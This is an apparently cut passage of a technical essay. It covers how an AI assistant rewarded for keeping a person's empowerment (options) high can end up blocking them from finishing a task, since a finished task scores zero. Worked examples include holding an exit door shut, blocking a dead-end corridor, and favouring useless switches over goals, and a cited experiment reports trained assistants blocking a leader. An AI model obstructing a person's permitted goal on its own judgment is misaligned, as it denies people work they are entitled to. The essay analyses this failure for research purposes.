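# Why an assistant that protects a person's options may stop them finishing a task: absorbing goals, horizon length and discounting

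## Empowerment and how an assistant uses it

Empowerment measures how far an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, can influence its own future. It is high when different actions reliably lead to different results, and zero when every action leads to the same result. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for simulated organisms. Roboticists and AI safety researchers have since applied it to machine assistants. An assistant can try to keep its user's empowerment high, and so protect the user's options without knowing what the user wants. But it may also get in the way when the user is about to finish a task, because the user's empowerment can be zero once the task is done.

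### States, actions and discounting

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) give the standard definitions in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance where a person stands and which doors are open. At each time step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting state to an end. The world is deterministic if every action in each state has exactly one possible outcome.

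The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, and it usually counts later rewards for less. It multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step from now and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps from now. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9 and to 100 with γ = 0.99, because an agent with a high discount factor gives far more weight to later rewards.

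### Why the measure exists

Most reward functions suit one task, so a designer has to write a new one for the next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), where they looked for a function that would help any organism survive in any surroundings. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same researchers, explains that natural selection gives sparse feedback and that a single wrong action can kill. An animal would therefore benefit from a local signal of which situations are good to be in, well before the consequences arrive.

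Their candidates for such a signal all widen the range of things their owner could do next: sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees, and money in a bank account. Players of the board game Othello use a similar rule of thumb when they try to keep many moves available. Klyubin and colleagues summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and empowerment measures how open those options are.

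An agent that seeks high empowerment doesn't need a separate rule for survival. If a predator eats it, all its actions have the same effect from then on and its empowerment drops to zero, so it will avoid the predator without being told that predators are bad. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, showed the same result in a standard control problem, balancing a pole. A controller that always moved towards higher empowerment kept the pole up from a wide range of starting positions, with no reward for doing so. Balancing is a favourable case, because the task has no finish and success means carrying on for as long as possible.

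Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) warned in *Empowerment*, a long introduction to the subject, that an empowerment-maximising program will not seek out a low-empowerment state, even if someone else has chosen it as the goal.

### The definition and the counting rule

The formal definition borrows from the theory of communication. An engineer who wants to know how good a telephone line is asks how much information can get from one end to the other. Klyubin and colleagues asked the same of an agent's actions: if the agent may choose any sequence of *n* actions, how much information about that choice can show up in the state of the world *n* steps later? The largest possible amount is the channel capacity, and this is the agent's *n*-step empowerment in state *s*:

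$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s)$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the actions, $S_n$ is the state after the last of them, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions, including at random. The original paper has the agent's sensor reading in place of the state, which makes no difference if the agent can see everything. The symbol *I* stands for mutual information, measured in bits, and it is the difference between two uncertainties:

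$$I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s) = H(S_n \mid s) - H(S_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_n,\,s)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up, before anyone knows what it does. It grows with the variety of places the agent can reach. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, which is due to chance. Subtracting it keeps chance from counting as empowerment. Suppose someone has two buttons, and each sets off the same fair coin toss. Both heads and tails are possible, but the choice of button doesn't affect which comes up, so the person's empowerment is zero.

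In a deterministic world the formula becomes much simpler, as Salge and colleagues show. The actions settle the outcome completely, so the second term is zero. What remains is to make the first term as large as possible, and uncertainty over a set of *N* states is largest when all *N* are equally likely. Each then has probability 1/*N*, and the uncertainty comes to

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{1}{N} = \log_2 N.$$

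In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in *n* steps. It is zero bits if the agent can reach only one state, one bit if it can reach two, and two bits if it can reach four.

The 2005 paper calculates this for an agent on an endless square grid that can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stand still. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step (2.32 bits), 13 in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 in five steps (5.93 bits). A box that the agent cannot move makes some of these cells unreachable and lowers the empowerment nearby. If the agent can push the box, empowerment there rises instead, to as much as 7.79 bits at five steps, because the agent can then produce different combinations of its own position and the box's.

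The number *n* is the look-ahead horizon. The count covers the states the agent can be in after exactly *n* steps, so states it can only pass through on the way are left out. On the grid, the nearer cells still count because the agent can walk to one of them and wait. The count depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. A person who has sat in a chair all day has the same empowerment as a restless person in that chair, provided both could get up. Some later work instead uses effective empowerment, which depends on the policy the person actually follows.

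### From one's own options to someone else's

For roughly the first decade, agents designed to maximise empowerment mostly maximised their own. Game designers were among those who tried having an agent maximise someone else's. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer-controlled companion that acts to raise the human player's empowerment, for example by shooting enemies who are trying to kill the player. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes empowerment as a general guideline for robots, with aims similar to those of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, including protecting the human partner. Salge and Polani saw an advantage in the robot not needing to understand human language or conventions first.

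A different argument has been more influential since then. An assistant is usually built to infer the person's goal from their behaviour and then help with it. This works well if the guess is right, but people do not always act consistently with their goals, and the real goal may not be among the candidates the assistant considers. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) suggested that the assistant raise the person's empowerment instead of guessing their goal, which makes it easier for them to reach whichever goal they have.

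They compared the two approaches on a small grid, where a simulated person walked towards a goal and only the assistant could move the heavy blocks in the way. In one set of 100 trials, the person started in the centre with a block on each side. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates succeeded every time if the true goal was one of them. When it was not, the success rate fell to 55%, and when every cell was a candidate it was 50%. In the failed trials, the assistant had put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in all its trials, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 with the goal-inferring assistant when the true goal was one of its two candidates.

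That is good evidence for cases where a person is trapped and the goal is unclear, but weaker evidence about finishing a task. The assistant's model let the person step into any free neighbouring cell, so they could walk through the goal like any other cell, and reaching it removed none of their options.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended the approach to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also avoid guessing what a particular person wants, arguing that human goals change and that behaviour does not reveal them uniquely. But they replace the 2005 measure with a different one because, in their view, a number of bits has no clear meaning in terms of goals a person can attain.

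### Two ways to write the assistant's objective

An assistant needs both a score for single states and a rule for comparing courses of action over time. The literature contains two broad forms of this rule.

One is to add up the person's empowerment at every step, with discounting. This is the level objective:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, E_n(s_t)$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the state at step *t*, $E_n$ is the person's empowerment in that state, and γ is the assistant's discount factor. Du and colleagues use a version that also includes an ordinary reward at each step, for instance for avoiding collisions, and a coefficient that weights the empowerment term against that reward. The level objective rewards the assistant for every step the person spends in a state with many options, and rewards it more if it creates new ones.

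The other form gives the assistant a task of its own and charges it for any loss of empowerment it causes. It descends from research on side effects, which asks how a robot can fetch a box without breaking the vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the task reward a penalty for the deviation between the current state and a baseline state, such as the state that would have come about if the robot had done nothing. They mention a reduction in empowerment as one possible deviation. They had the robot's own empowerment in mind, but the expression carries over to a person's. This gives the drop penalty, with which the assistant receives at each step

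$$r_t - \beta\,\max\bigl(0,\;E_n(s'_{t+1}) - E_n(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the assistant's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, and β sets the size of the charge. The maximum with zero makes the penalty one-sided: a loss costs something, and a gain earns nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues raised an objection to this penalty themselves. Empowerment depends on how many states are within reach, not on which ones. If a robot destroys one option and supplies another, the total can stay the same, and the penalty is then zero. The level objective has the same problem because it uses the same count.

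### The room example

We can calculate all this for a very small world, a room with an exit and seven places where a person can stand. The person wants to leave through the exit, but the assistant does not know that. The assistant controls only the exit door, which it can leave open or hold shut. In each step, the person can stay in place, move to any of the other six places, or leave through the exit if the door is open. A person who tries the shut door stays where they are. Everything is deterministic.

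The example resembles a sketch Du and colleagues use to explain their method, in which a robot operates four doors. One door is too small for the person, and another leads to the same location as its neighbour. Opening those two adds nothing to the person's empowerment, because only distinct outcomes count towards it.

With the door open and *n* = 1, the person has 8 possible outcomes, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With the door shut, they have 7, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits.

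For *n* = 2, there are 8 × 8 = 64 sequences of two actions. If the door stays shut for both steps, all 64 end in one of the seven places, which again gives 2.81 bits. If the door stays open, 56 of the sequences begin with a move to one of the seven places, and together they have 8 possible outcomes, which are the seven places and the position just through the exit. The other 8 sequences go through the exit first, and where they end depends on what the model puts on the far side. If they lead to no additional state, the total stays at 8, or 3 bits.

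| Exit door | Outcomes, *n* = 1 | Outcomes, *n* = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 8 | 8 | 3 bits |
| Held shut | 7 | 7 | 2.81 bits |

Holding the door shut therefore reduces the person's empowerment by 0.19 bits. This is a small reduction for losing the one thing the person wants, and blocking any of the other seven places would have reduced it by the same amount. The logarithm makes the reduction even smaller, because going from eight options to seven removes only 0.19 bits, while going from two to one removes a whole bit.

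While the person stays in the room, both objectives score an open door higher than a shut one. Over three steps with γ = 0.9, the level objective gives 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 with the door open and about 7.61 with it shut. The drop penalty, measured against a baseline with the door open, subtracts 0.19β for each step on which the assistant holds the door shut. But an open door also lets the person leave, and the assistant then has to score the state on the other side.

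## Why a finished task scores the same as a disaster

Suppose there is a single state beyond the exit, and the person stays in it whatever they do. Designers often model the end of a task this way because they care whether the person gets out and have no reason to describe the street outside. The person's empowerment in that state is zero, the same as if they had died in the room.

### Absorbing states, terminal states, dead ends and time limits

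An absorbing state is one that an agent cannot leave, whatever action it takes. Death is the usual example, and *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) uses "death" and "absorbing" for the same states.

A terminal state is a state that ends the episode, so nothing after it adds to the score. Checkmate is terminal in a chess program. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning, in which termination covers both success and failure. Towers and colleagues note that theorists usually represent a terminal state as an absorbing state with a reward of zero. The total is the same either way, because adding zeros forever gives the same sum as stopping.

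A dead end is a region where the person has few options but can still leave, such as an alley with a wall at the far end. Someone at the wall can only wait or turn back, but turning back restores all their options. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses the term for a much worse condition, in which a bad outcome is certain whatever treatment the patient receives.

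A time limit stops the episode wherever the person happens to be. An experimenter who ends a session after thirty minutes may leave the participant in the middle of the room with every option open. Whether an episode ends at a time limit or in a terminal state affects what a program learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line is terminal, the program can cross it in a way that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the race stops only because time is up, the program should drive as if the race were going to continue, and the designer should estimate the value the car's last position still has. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) did this with a simulated hopping robot in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for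 at least a million.

### Why the score is zero, and why nothing scores lower

In an absorbing state, every sequence of actions leaves the person in that same state, so they can reach exactly one state in *n* steps. Since log₂ 1 = 0, their empowerment is zero whether *n* is 1 or 1,000. The general formula also gives zero, because the person's future state is certain both before and after learning their actions. Both terms are therefore zero for every way of choosing the actions, and so is the maximum. Effective empowerment is also zero, because no policy has any influence in an absorbing state.

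No state can score below zero. In a deterministic world the person always ends up somewhere, so the count is at least one and its logarithm at least zero. In a world with chance, write *a* for a whole sequence of *n* actions and *s′* for the state in which it ends. For any way of choosing the actions in state *s*,

$$-I(A;S_n\mid s)=\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s')}{p(s'\mid a)}\;\le\;\log_2\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s')\;\le\;\log_2 1=0.$$

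The sums run over the combinations that can occur, and all the probabilities are conditional on starting from *s*. The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. The mutual information is therefore never negative, and neither is its maximum.

Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment in a small example with three states, one of them absorbing. The absorbing state had zero empowerment at every horizon from one step to five, and they called absorbing states "dead". Many sequences of actions led into it from one of the other states, yet that other state's empowerment stayed the same at every horizon, equivalent to two distinct outcomes. A person's empowerment need not decline as they approach an absorbing state. In the room example, it is 3 bits right up to the exit and 0 bits one step later.

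A person who has reached their goal, a person who has died and a person locked permanently in a cell too small to move in all score zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts no reward after an episode ends, but it can still distinguish success from failure. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, good and bad terminal states are all worth zero, but the steps leading into them earn different rewards. A designer could give +1 for recovery and −1 for death. The level objective has no such term because it depends only on which state the person is in. To add a reward for entering the right state, a designer would have to know which state that was.

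Trapping the person in a larger space scores higher than letting them finish the task. If the assistant keeps the exit shut forever, the person still has seven places to stand, which gives 2.81 bits at every step.

### The argument for blocking the finish

The case against an empowerment-maximising assistant has four premises:

1. The finish is an absorbing state.
2. An absorbing state scores zero.
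3. The assistant's own score depends on the person's empowerment at later steps.
4. The assistant can affect whether the person finishes.

The assistant therefore scores higher by preventing the finish, as long as the person has some options in the meantime and nothing else in the assistant's objective outweighs them. In the room example, over three steps with γ = 0.9, the level objective gave 7.61 with the door shut. If the door is open and the person leaves at the first step, the total is 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. The assistant does better by holding the door shut, although an open door scored higher when the person stayed inside.

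The finish is absorbing only if nothing follows it. Jung and colleagues also calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi. After each delivery, the simulation puts the taxi back in the centre of the map with a new passenger to collect. With a passenger on board, the taxi's empowerment rises near the destination, because delivery lets it reach states it could not otherwise reach so quickly. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, with a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward if they can eventually reach every state. That condition fails once they have entered an absorbing state.

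A different measure might give a finished task a score above zero. The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose counts a goal the person has already reached as 1, but it then adds up the goals and takes the logarithm, so an end state that satisfies only one goal still scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Even a positive score might not be enough, because the argument works whenever finishing the task scores lower than the alternative.

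A designer could also leave later empowerment out of the assistant's score. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) compare staying at a mountain's peak, from which many trails lead down, with walking down one of the trails. An agent that is rewarded at every step for its highest possible empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there. If the agent instead gets a single score, measured from the peak, for how well its choices determine where it ends up, it has to walk down. The places at the bottom then count as outcomes but don't receive scores of their own. In the room example, an assistant that judged only the person's starting state would open the door, since 3 bits is more than 2.81.

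*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a case where an assistant scored at a single state still prefers to block every goal. The person has three steps and wants to reach one of four goals. Under one policy, the assistant lets them enter any of the four, where they then stay. Under the other, it blocks all four and lets them flip one of seven switches, unrelated to their goals, at each step.

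Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count distinct paths through the states, which gives higher totals than counting only the final states. With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven, or change nothing), which makes 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the goals available, they can enter any of the four at any of the three steps or not at all, which makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore 5.30 bits higher with the useless switches. Counting only final states, as in the 2005 definition, gives 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 bits for the goals.

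If the person could move freely between the starting point and the four goals, they would have 5³ = 125 paths, or 6.97 bits. So about 3.27 bits of the 5.30-bit gap come from the goals being absorbing, and the other 2.03 from there being more switches than goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the example to bring out the difference, so it doesn't indicate how often such a choice would come up. But it shows that a designer can drop the assumption about later empowerment and still get an assistant that stops the person from finishing the task.

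The last premise is the easiest to check. The assistant in the room controls the only way out, so it can lock someone in, which an assistant that only suggests a route cannot do. An assistant with physical control can also block a goal by mistake, as occasionally happened in Du and colleagues' grid world when the measure of empowerment was inaccurate.

### Whether real finishes are absorbing

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a finished task is a state nobody can leave. That is true of death, but much less clear for the tasks people ask assistants to help with.

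Once a game of chess is won, no further move can change the result. In the software that Towers and colleagues describe, a program cannot take another step after a terminal state until somebody resets the environment. The player can still stand up, go home or ask for a rematch, so the won game is an absorbing state only because the model leaves out everything beyond the board.

A posted letter is different because the sender really can't get it back, though they can still do everything else. If the room has a letterbox in place of the exit, a person at the letterbox who still has the letter has two sets of outcomes. With *n* = 2, they can finish in any of the seven places with the letter unposted, or post it first and finish in any of the seven with it posted. That makes 14 outcomes, or 3.81 bits. After posting, 7 outcomes remain, or 2.81 bits. Posting the letter therefore reduces the person's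 empowerment by exactly one bit, the value of a yes-or-no choice that they have now made. In a model that contained only the letter, the same event would be absorbing and the person's empowerment would be zero.

Losing one bit is far better than falling to zero, but an assistant designed only to keep empowerment high would still score slightly higher by covering the letterbox. The exception is when posting the letter leads to something new, such as a reply.

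Suppose next that the person's goal lies inside a dead-end tunnel one cell wide. In the tunnel they can go forward, go back or stay, so their empowerment over one step is 1.58 bits, compared with 2.32 on the open grid. At the closed end they can only go back or stay, which gives 1 bit. The model describes these options accurately. The finish is not absorbing, since the person can recover the other options by walking out, but they still have to give up empowerment to reach the goal. An assistant that adds up empowerment therefore has a reason to keep them out of the tunnel, and a better model of what happens afterwards won't remove that reason as long as the person wants to stay inside.

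*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a more serious example, a family deciding to have a child. Parents have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason. Parenthood is irreversible, but it still leaves a great many choices. Whether the family's empowerment falls depends on how the model's states are defined. It falls if the states are holiday destinations, but could well rise if they include all the ways a child might grow up. The designer decides this when choosing the states, possibly without having thought about families.

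Of these examples, only the won game depends entirely on where the model stops. With the letter, the tunnel and perhaps the child, the person really does give up some options, so there is still a weaker argument for blocking.

### A measure with a floor above zero

If the trouble comes from the zero, a measure with a higher minimum might avoid it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer one, which they call POWER. They wanted to know whether AI systems would tend to seek power for themselves, but the definition works for a person too. It draws a reward for every state at random, asks how well the agent could do from state *s* if it acted perfectly, and averages the answer over many draws:

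$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect from *s* when the rewards are *R*. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward for the current state because the agent can't control already being there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Let the rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Beyond the exit, the person collects the same reward R forever, so $V^*_R$ is R/(1 − γ), and subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, leaves R, which averages 0.5. In the room with the door open, the best plan is to go straight to the state with the highest reward of the eight and stay there. The largest of *k* uniform draws averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so the score is 8/9, or 0.89. With the door shut, the person has seven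 states and scores 7/8, or 0.88. The discount factor cancels in all three cases.

| Where the person is | Empowerment | POWER, rewards from 0 to 1 | POWER, rewards from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, door open | 3 bits | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Room, door shut | 2.81 bits | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Beyond the exit | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 |

The order is the same in every column. Turner and colleagues find the same pattern in their example, where an absorbing state (they call it "terminal") scores 1/2 and a state with two lasting choices scores 2/3. If the assistant adds up POWER over three steps with γ = 0.9, it gets 1.74 when the person leaves at once and 2.37 when the door stays shut. Leaving now scores 74% of what blocking does, compared with 39% under empowerment. Another term in the objective could therefore more easily change the assistant's choice, but an assistant that maximises POWER alone still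 keeps the door shut.

The floor of 0.5 is the average of the rewards and, as the last column shows, has little to do with the finish. If the rewards run from −1 to 1, the floor is back at zero.

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends heavily on the distribution of rewards, and that an absorbing state scores highest if every draw puts the reward there. If we give the exit a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the person scores 1 beyond the exit, 1 in the room with the door open and 0 with it shut. The assistant then opens the door, but only because the designer has told it where the person wants to go.

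## The look-ahead horizon: when seeing further helps and when it does not

A person at the closed end of a tunnel scores 1 bit at *n* = 1, because in one step they can only wait or turn back. In ten steps they could be well outside the tunnel. A state's score therefore depends on how many steps the designer counts, and near a goal the number of steps can decide whether the assistant helps or blocks the person.

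### A corridor that leads somewhere

Suppose the room's exit door is open and leads into a corridor three cells long, which ends in a hall with 20 places. In the corridor, the person can step forward, step back or wait. In the hall, as in the room, they can move from any place to any other in one step, or leave through the door.

| *n* | States within reach from the room | Empowerment in the room | States within reach from the middle of the corridor | Empowerment in the middle of the corridor |
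|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 3 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 30 | 4.91 bits |
| 4 | 11 | 3.46 bits | 30 | 4.91 bits |
| 5 | 30 | 4.91 bits | 30 | 4.91 bits |

A person in the middle of the corridor can reach only the three corridor cells in one step. In two steps they can also get just inside the room or the hall, and in three they can be anywhere in the building. Walking from the room to the middle of the corridor lowers the person's empowerment when it is measured over one or two steps (*n* = 1 or 2), but raises it when it is measured over three or four (*n* = 3 or 4).

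An agent with a short horizon favours open spaces. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran an agent that maximised its own five-step empowerment on a grid with four rooms and a food source in the corner of each. It went to the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells in five steps. It then alternated between there and the food, which it visited only when its energy was low, and saw little of the rest of the grid. An assistant that scores a person's position by the same measure will favour the middle of the room for them, whatever they want to do.

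At *n* = 5 the difference between the room and the corridor disappears. The same happens in any finite, deterministic world where the person can wait and can get from every state to every other. Once *n* is large enough for them to make the longest of these journeys, every state has the same score, the logarithm of the total number of states, so the assistant has no reason to keep them out of any state.

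But a horizon long enough to make every place look equally good hides delays, so the assistant may also have no reason to help. If we add a back staircase of eight cells from the room to the hall and the assistant shuts the exit door, the person can still get to the hall, but it takes nine steps instead of four. At *n* = 12 they can reach all 38 states from the room with the door open or shut, so their empowerment there is 5.25 bits either way. The assistant therefore gains nothing by opening the door to save them the longer walk.

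### The same corridor with a wall at the end

In the next example, the hall and the staircase are gone, the corridor ends in a wall, and the person's goal is in the last cell. They want to go there and stay. The table compares their empowerment in the room with their empowerment at the goal, both when they can walk out again and when the goal is absorbing.

| *n* | Room, door shut | Room, door open | At the goal, if they can leave | At the goal, if it is absorbing |
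|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.81 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2.81 bits | 3.17 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 2.81 bits | 3.32 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 or more | 2.81 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

If the person can leave the goal, their empowerment there rises with the horizon. In four steps they can walk back along the corridor and reach any place in the room, so from *n* = 4 the goal scores as much as the open room and more than the locked one. If the goal is absorbing, its score stays at zero at every horizon.

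Suppose the assistant uses the level objective and must choose between leaving the door open and holding it shut for good. If the door is open, the person walks straight to the goal and stays there. At *n* = 1, they score 3 bits in the room, 1.58 bits in each of the first two corridor cells, and 1 bit at every step after that. With the door shut, they score 2.81 bits at every step.

When the assistant's discount factor is 0.7, the open door gives a total of 6.03 and the shut door 9.36, so the assistant blocks the corridor. At 0.1, the totals are 3.18 for the open door and 3.12 for the shut door, and the assistant narrowly prefers the open door because it gives the person's later steps so little weight.

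At *n* = 4, the person scores 3.32 bits in every cell, including the goal. With a discount factor of 0.7, the open door is now worth 11.07 and the shut door is still worth 9.36. The assistant lets the person through, and would at any discount factor, because the open door scores higher at every step.

If the goal is absorbing, the person scores 3.32 bits for each of three steps and zero after that. At *n* = 4 and a discount factor of 0.7, leaving the door open is worth 7.27 and blocking it is worth 9.36, so the assistant blocks it. A longer horizon doesn't change either total, because at *n* = 4 the person can already reach every state from the room and from the first two cells of the corridor.

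In a larger world, a longer horizon makes the problem worse. On the endless grid from the 2005 paper, a person's empowerment rises from 2.32 bits with a one-step horizon (*n* = 1) to 5.93 bits with a five-step horizon (*n* = 5). Their empowerment in an absorbing goal is zero at both horizons, so the loss from entering one more than doubles.

### The Door and Dead End experiments

An early experiment found this kind of blocking in trained assistants. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted an assistant that could help another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. They rewarded the assistant for giving the leader more choice.

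They measured choice in three ways. The first is the number of states the leader can reach in *n* steps. The second is the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps, or how uncertain that state is. This measure gives little weight to states the leader is very unlikely to reach. The third and simplest is the entropy of the leader's next action, which requires looking ahead no more than one step.

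These measures are close to empowerment but not identical. In a deterministic world, the logarithm of the number of reachable states equals the leader's empowerment. The entropy of the leader's future state lacks the term that corrects for chance, so random outcomes can count as choice. An absorbing state gets the lowest possible score on both measures, which is 1 for the number of reachable states and 0 for entropy.

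The horizon experiments used two small grids. In the Door grid, a door separates the leader from an apple and stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch, so the leader can't reach the apple without help. In the Dead End grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a short corridor. The leader needs no help there, but the assistant can block the corridor by standing at its entrance.

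Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the leader to go for the apple, then kept its behaviour fixed while the assistant learned. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 for the assistant, and counted a run as a success if the leader got the apple. In the Door grid, the assistant learned to stand on the switch when both the horizon and the discount factor were large. When both were small, it learned no useful behaviour and the leader stayed behind the door.

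In the Dead End grid, an assistant with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance to the corridor. Franzmeyer and colleagues explain that the corridor had a low choice score, so the assistant kept the leader out of it. When the horizon and discount factor were both large, the assistant moved out of the way and the leader reached the apple. They recommend that combination because it worked in both grids.

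The calculation for the walled corridor gives the same pattern. With a discount factor of 0.7, the assistant blocks the leader at *n* = 1 but not at *n* = 4. The calculation also explains why the high discount factor is harmful only with the short horizon. A high discount factor makes the assistant give more weight to the leader's time in the corridor. That time scores badly with a short horizon, but about as well as time anywhere else with a long one.

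Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested AvE, the method of Du and colleagues, on both grids. It opened the door at *n* = 3 but not at *n* = 1 or *n* = 12. In the Dead End grid, it blocked the corridor at *n* = 3 and *n* = 12 but not at *n* = 1, so longer horizons did worse, whereas with the choice measures they did better. None of the three horizons worked in both grids.

An exact count of reachable states would not behave like this. Because the leader can wait, a longer horizon never removes a state from the count, and the open door should add at least as many states at *n* = 12 as at *n* = 3. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that AvE instead uses a proxy for empowerment based on how varied the final states are. Du and colleagues had seen inaccurate estimates lead to blocking in their grid world, and such errors probably contributed here. A longer horizon gives an estimator more sequences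 to cover. With five actions per step, there are 125 sequences of three actions and about 244 million of twelve, so a horizon that would work with an exact count may fail with an estimate.

Whether these results apply to finished tasks depends on what happens when the leader eats the apple. The state in the grid experiments records whether the apple is present or eaten, and an episode lasts 25 steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues give no rule that eating the apple ends the episode, so on their description the leader can walk back out of the corridor afterwards. The success at long horizons is therefore evidence about goals in dead ends, not about absorbing goals.

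Even with an absorbing apple, these settings would have been a mild test. With a discount factor of 0.7, everything from the eleventh step onwards makes up less than 3% of the total weight in an infinite sum. At that setting, an assistant may let the leader finish only because it gives little weight to what follows.

### Counting trajectories instead of final states

The horizon matters even more if the designer counts trajectories, the full sequences of states the person passes through, instead of final states. Two routes to the same place count as two trajectories but only one final state. The 2005 definition counts final states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count trajectories over *T* steps, and they let the person respond to each state as they reach it instead of fixing all their actions in advance.

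The trajectory-based version of empowerment is never lower than the original, because the trajectory includes the final state and the person can still follow a fixed plan. In a deterministic world, reacting to each state adds nothing, since the person can predict every state from their own actions. Trajectory-based empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible trajectories.

In the room with the door shut, the person has seven choices at every step, so there are 7 trajectories over one step, 49 over two and 343 over three. Counting trajectories over *T* steps gives *T* log₂ 7 bits, or 28.07 bits at *T* = 10. Counting final states gives 2.81 bits at any horizon.

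If the door is open and the exit is absorbing, the person can also leave at any step, after which their trajectory has only one possible continuation. The number of trajectories is

$$7^T + \left(7^{T-1} + 7^{T-2} + \dots + 1\right),$$

where the first term counts those that stay in the room and each term in the brackets counts those that leave at a particular step. At *T* = 3 this comes to 343 + 57 = 400. The sum in the brackets is always about a sixth of the first term, so the open exit adds about 0.22 bits at any window longer than one step. An eighth place in the room, which the person could leave again, would add 0.19 bits *per step*, or 1.93 bits at *T* = 10.

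Once the person has left through the exit, only one trajectory remains, so their empowerment is zero. The gap between being locked in and having left is therefore 2.81 bits at *T* = 1 and 28.07 bits at *T* = 10. When the designer counts trajectories, each additional step increases the person's empowerment if they are locked in but not if they have left.

#### The switches and the goals over longer windows

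The example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues in which an assistant prefers useless switches to the person's goals is one instance of a general result. The same count with *m* switches, *N* goals and *T* steps gives (*m* + 1) to the power *T* trajectories for the switches and *NT* + 1 for the goals. The two scores are

$$E_{\text{switches}} = T\log_2(m+1), \qquad E_{\text{goals}} = \log_2(NT+1).$$

The first score grows in proportion to *T*, while the second grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The proof depends on this difference and explicitly assumes that the goals are absorbing, meaning that a person who enters a goal room stays there for the rest of the window. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat an interaction that ends early the same way, by repeating its last state until the window is full, so making the goals terminal would not change the result.

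The table gives the scores for their case of seven switches and four goals, with a longer window added. It also shows what would happen if the person could move freely between the starting point and the four goals, and what changes if the designer counts final states.

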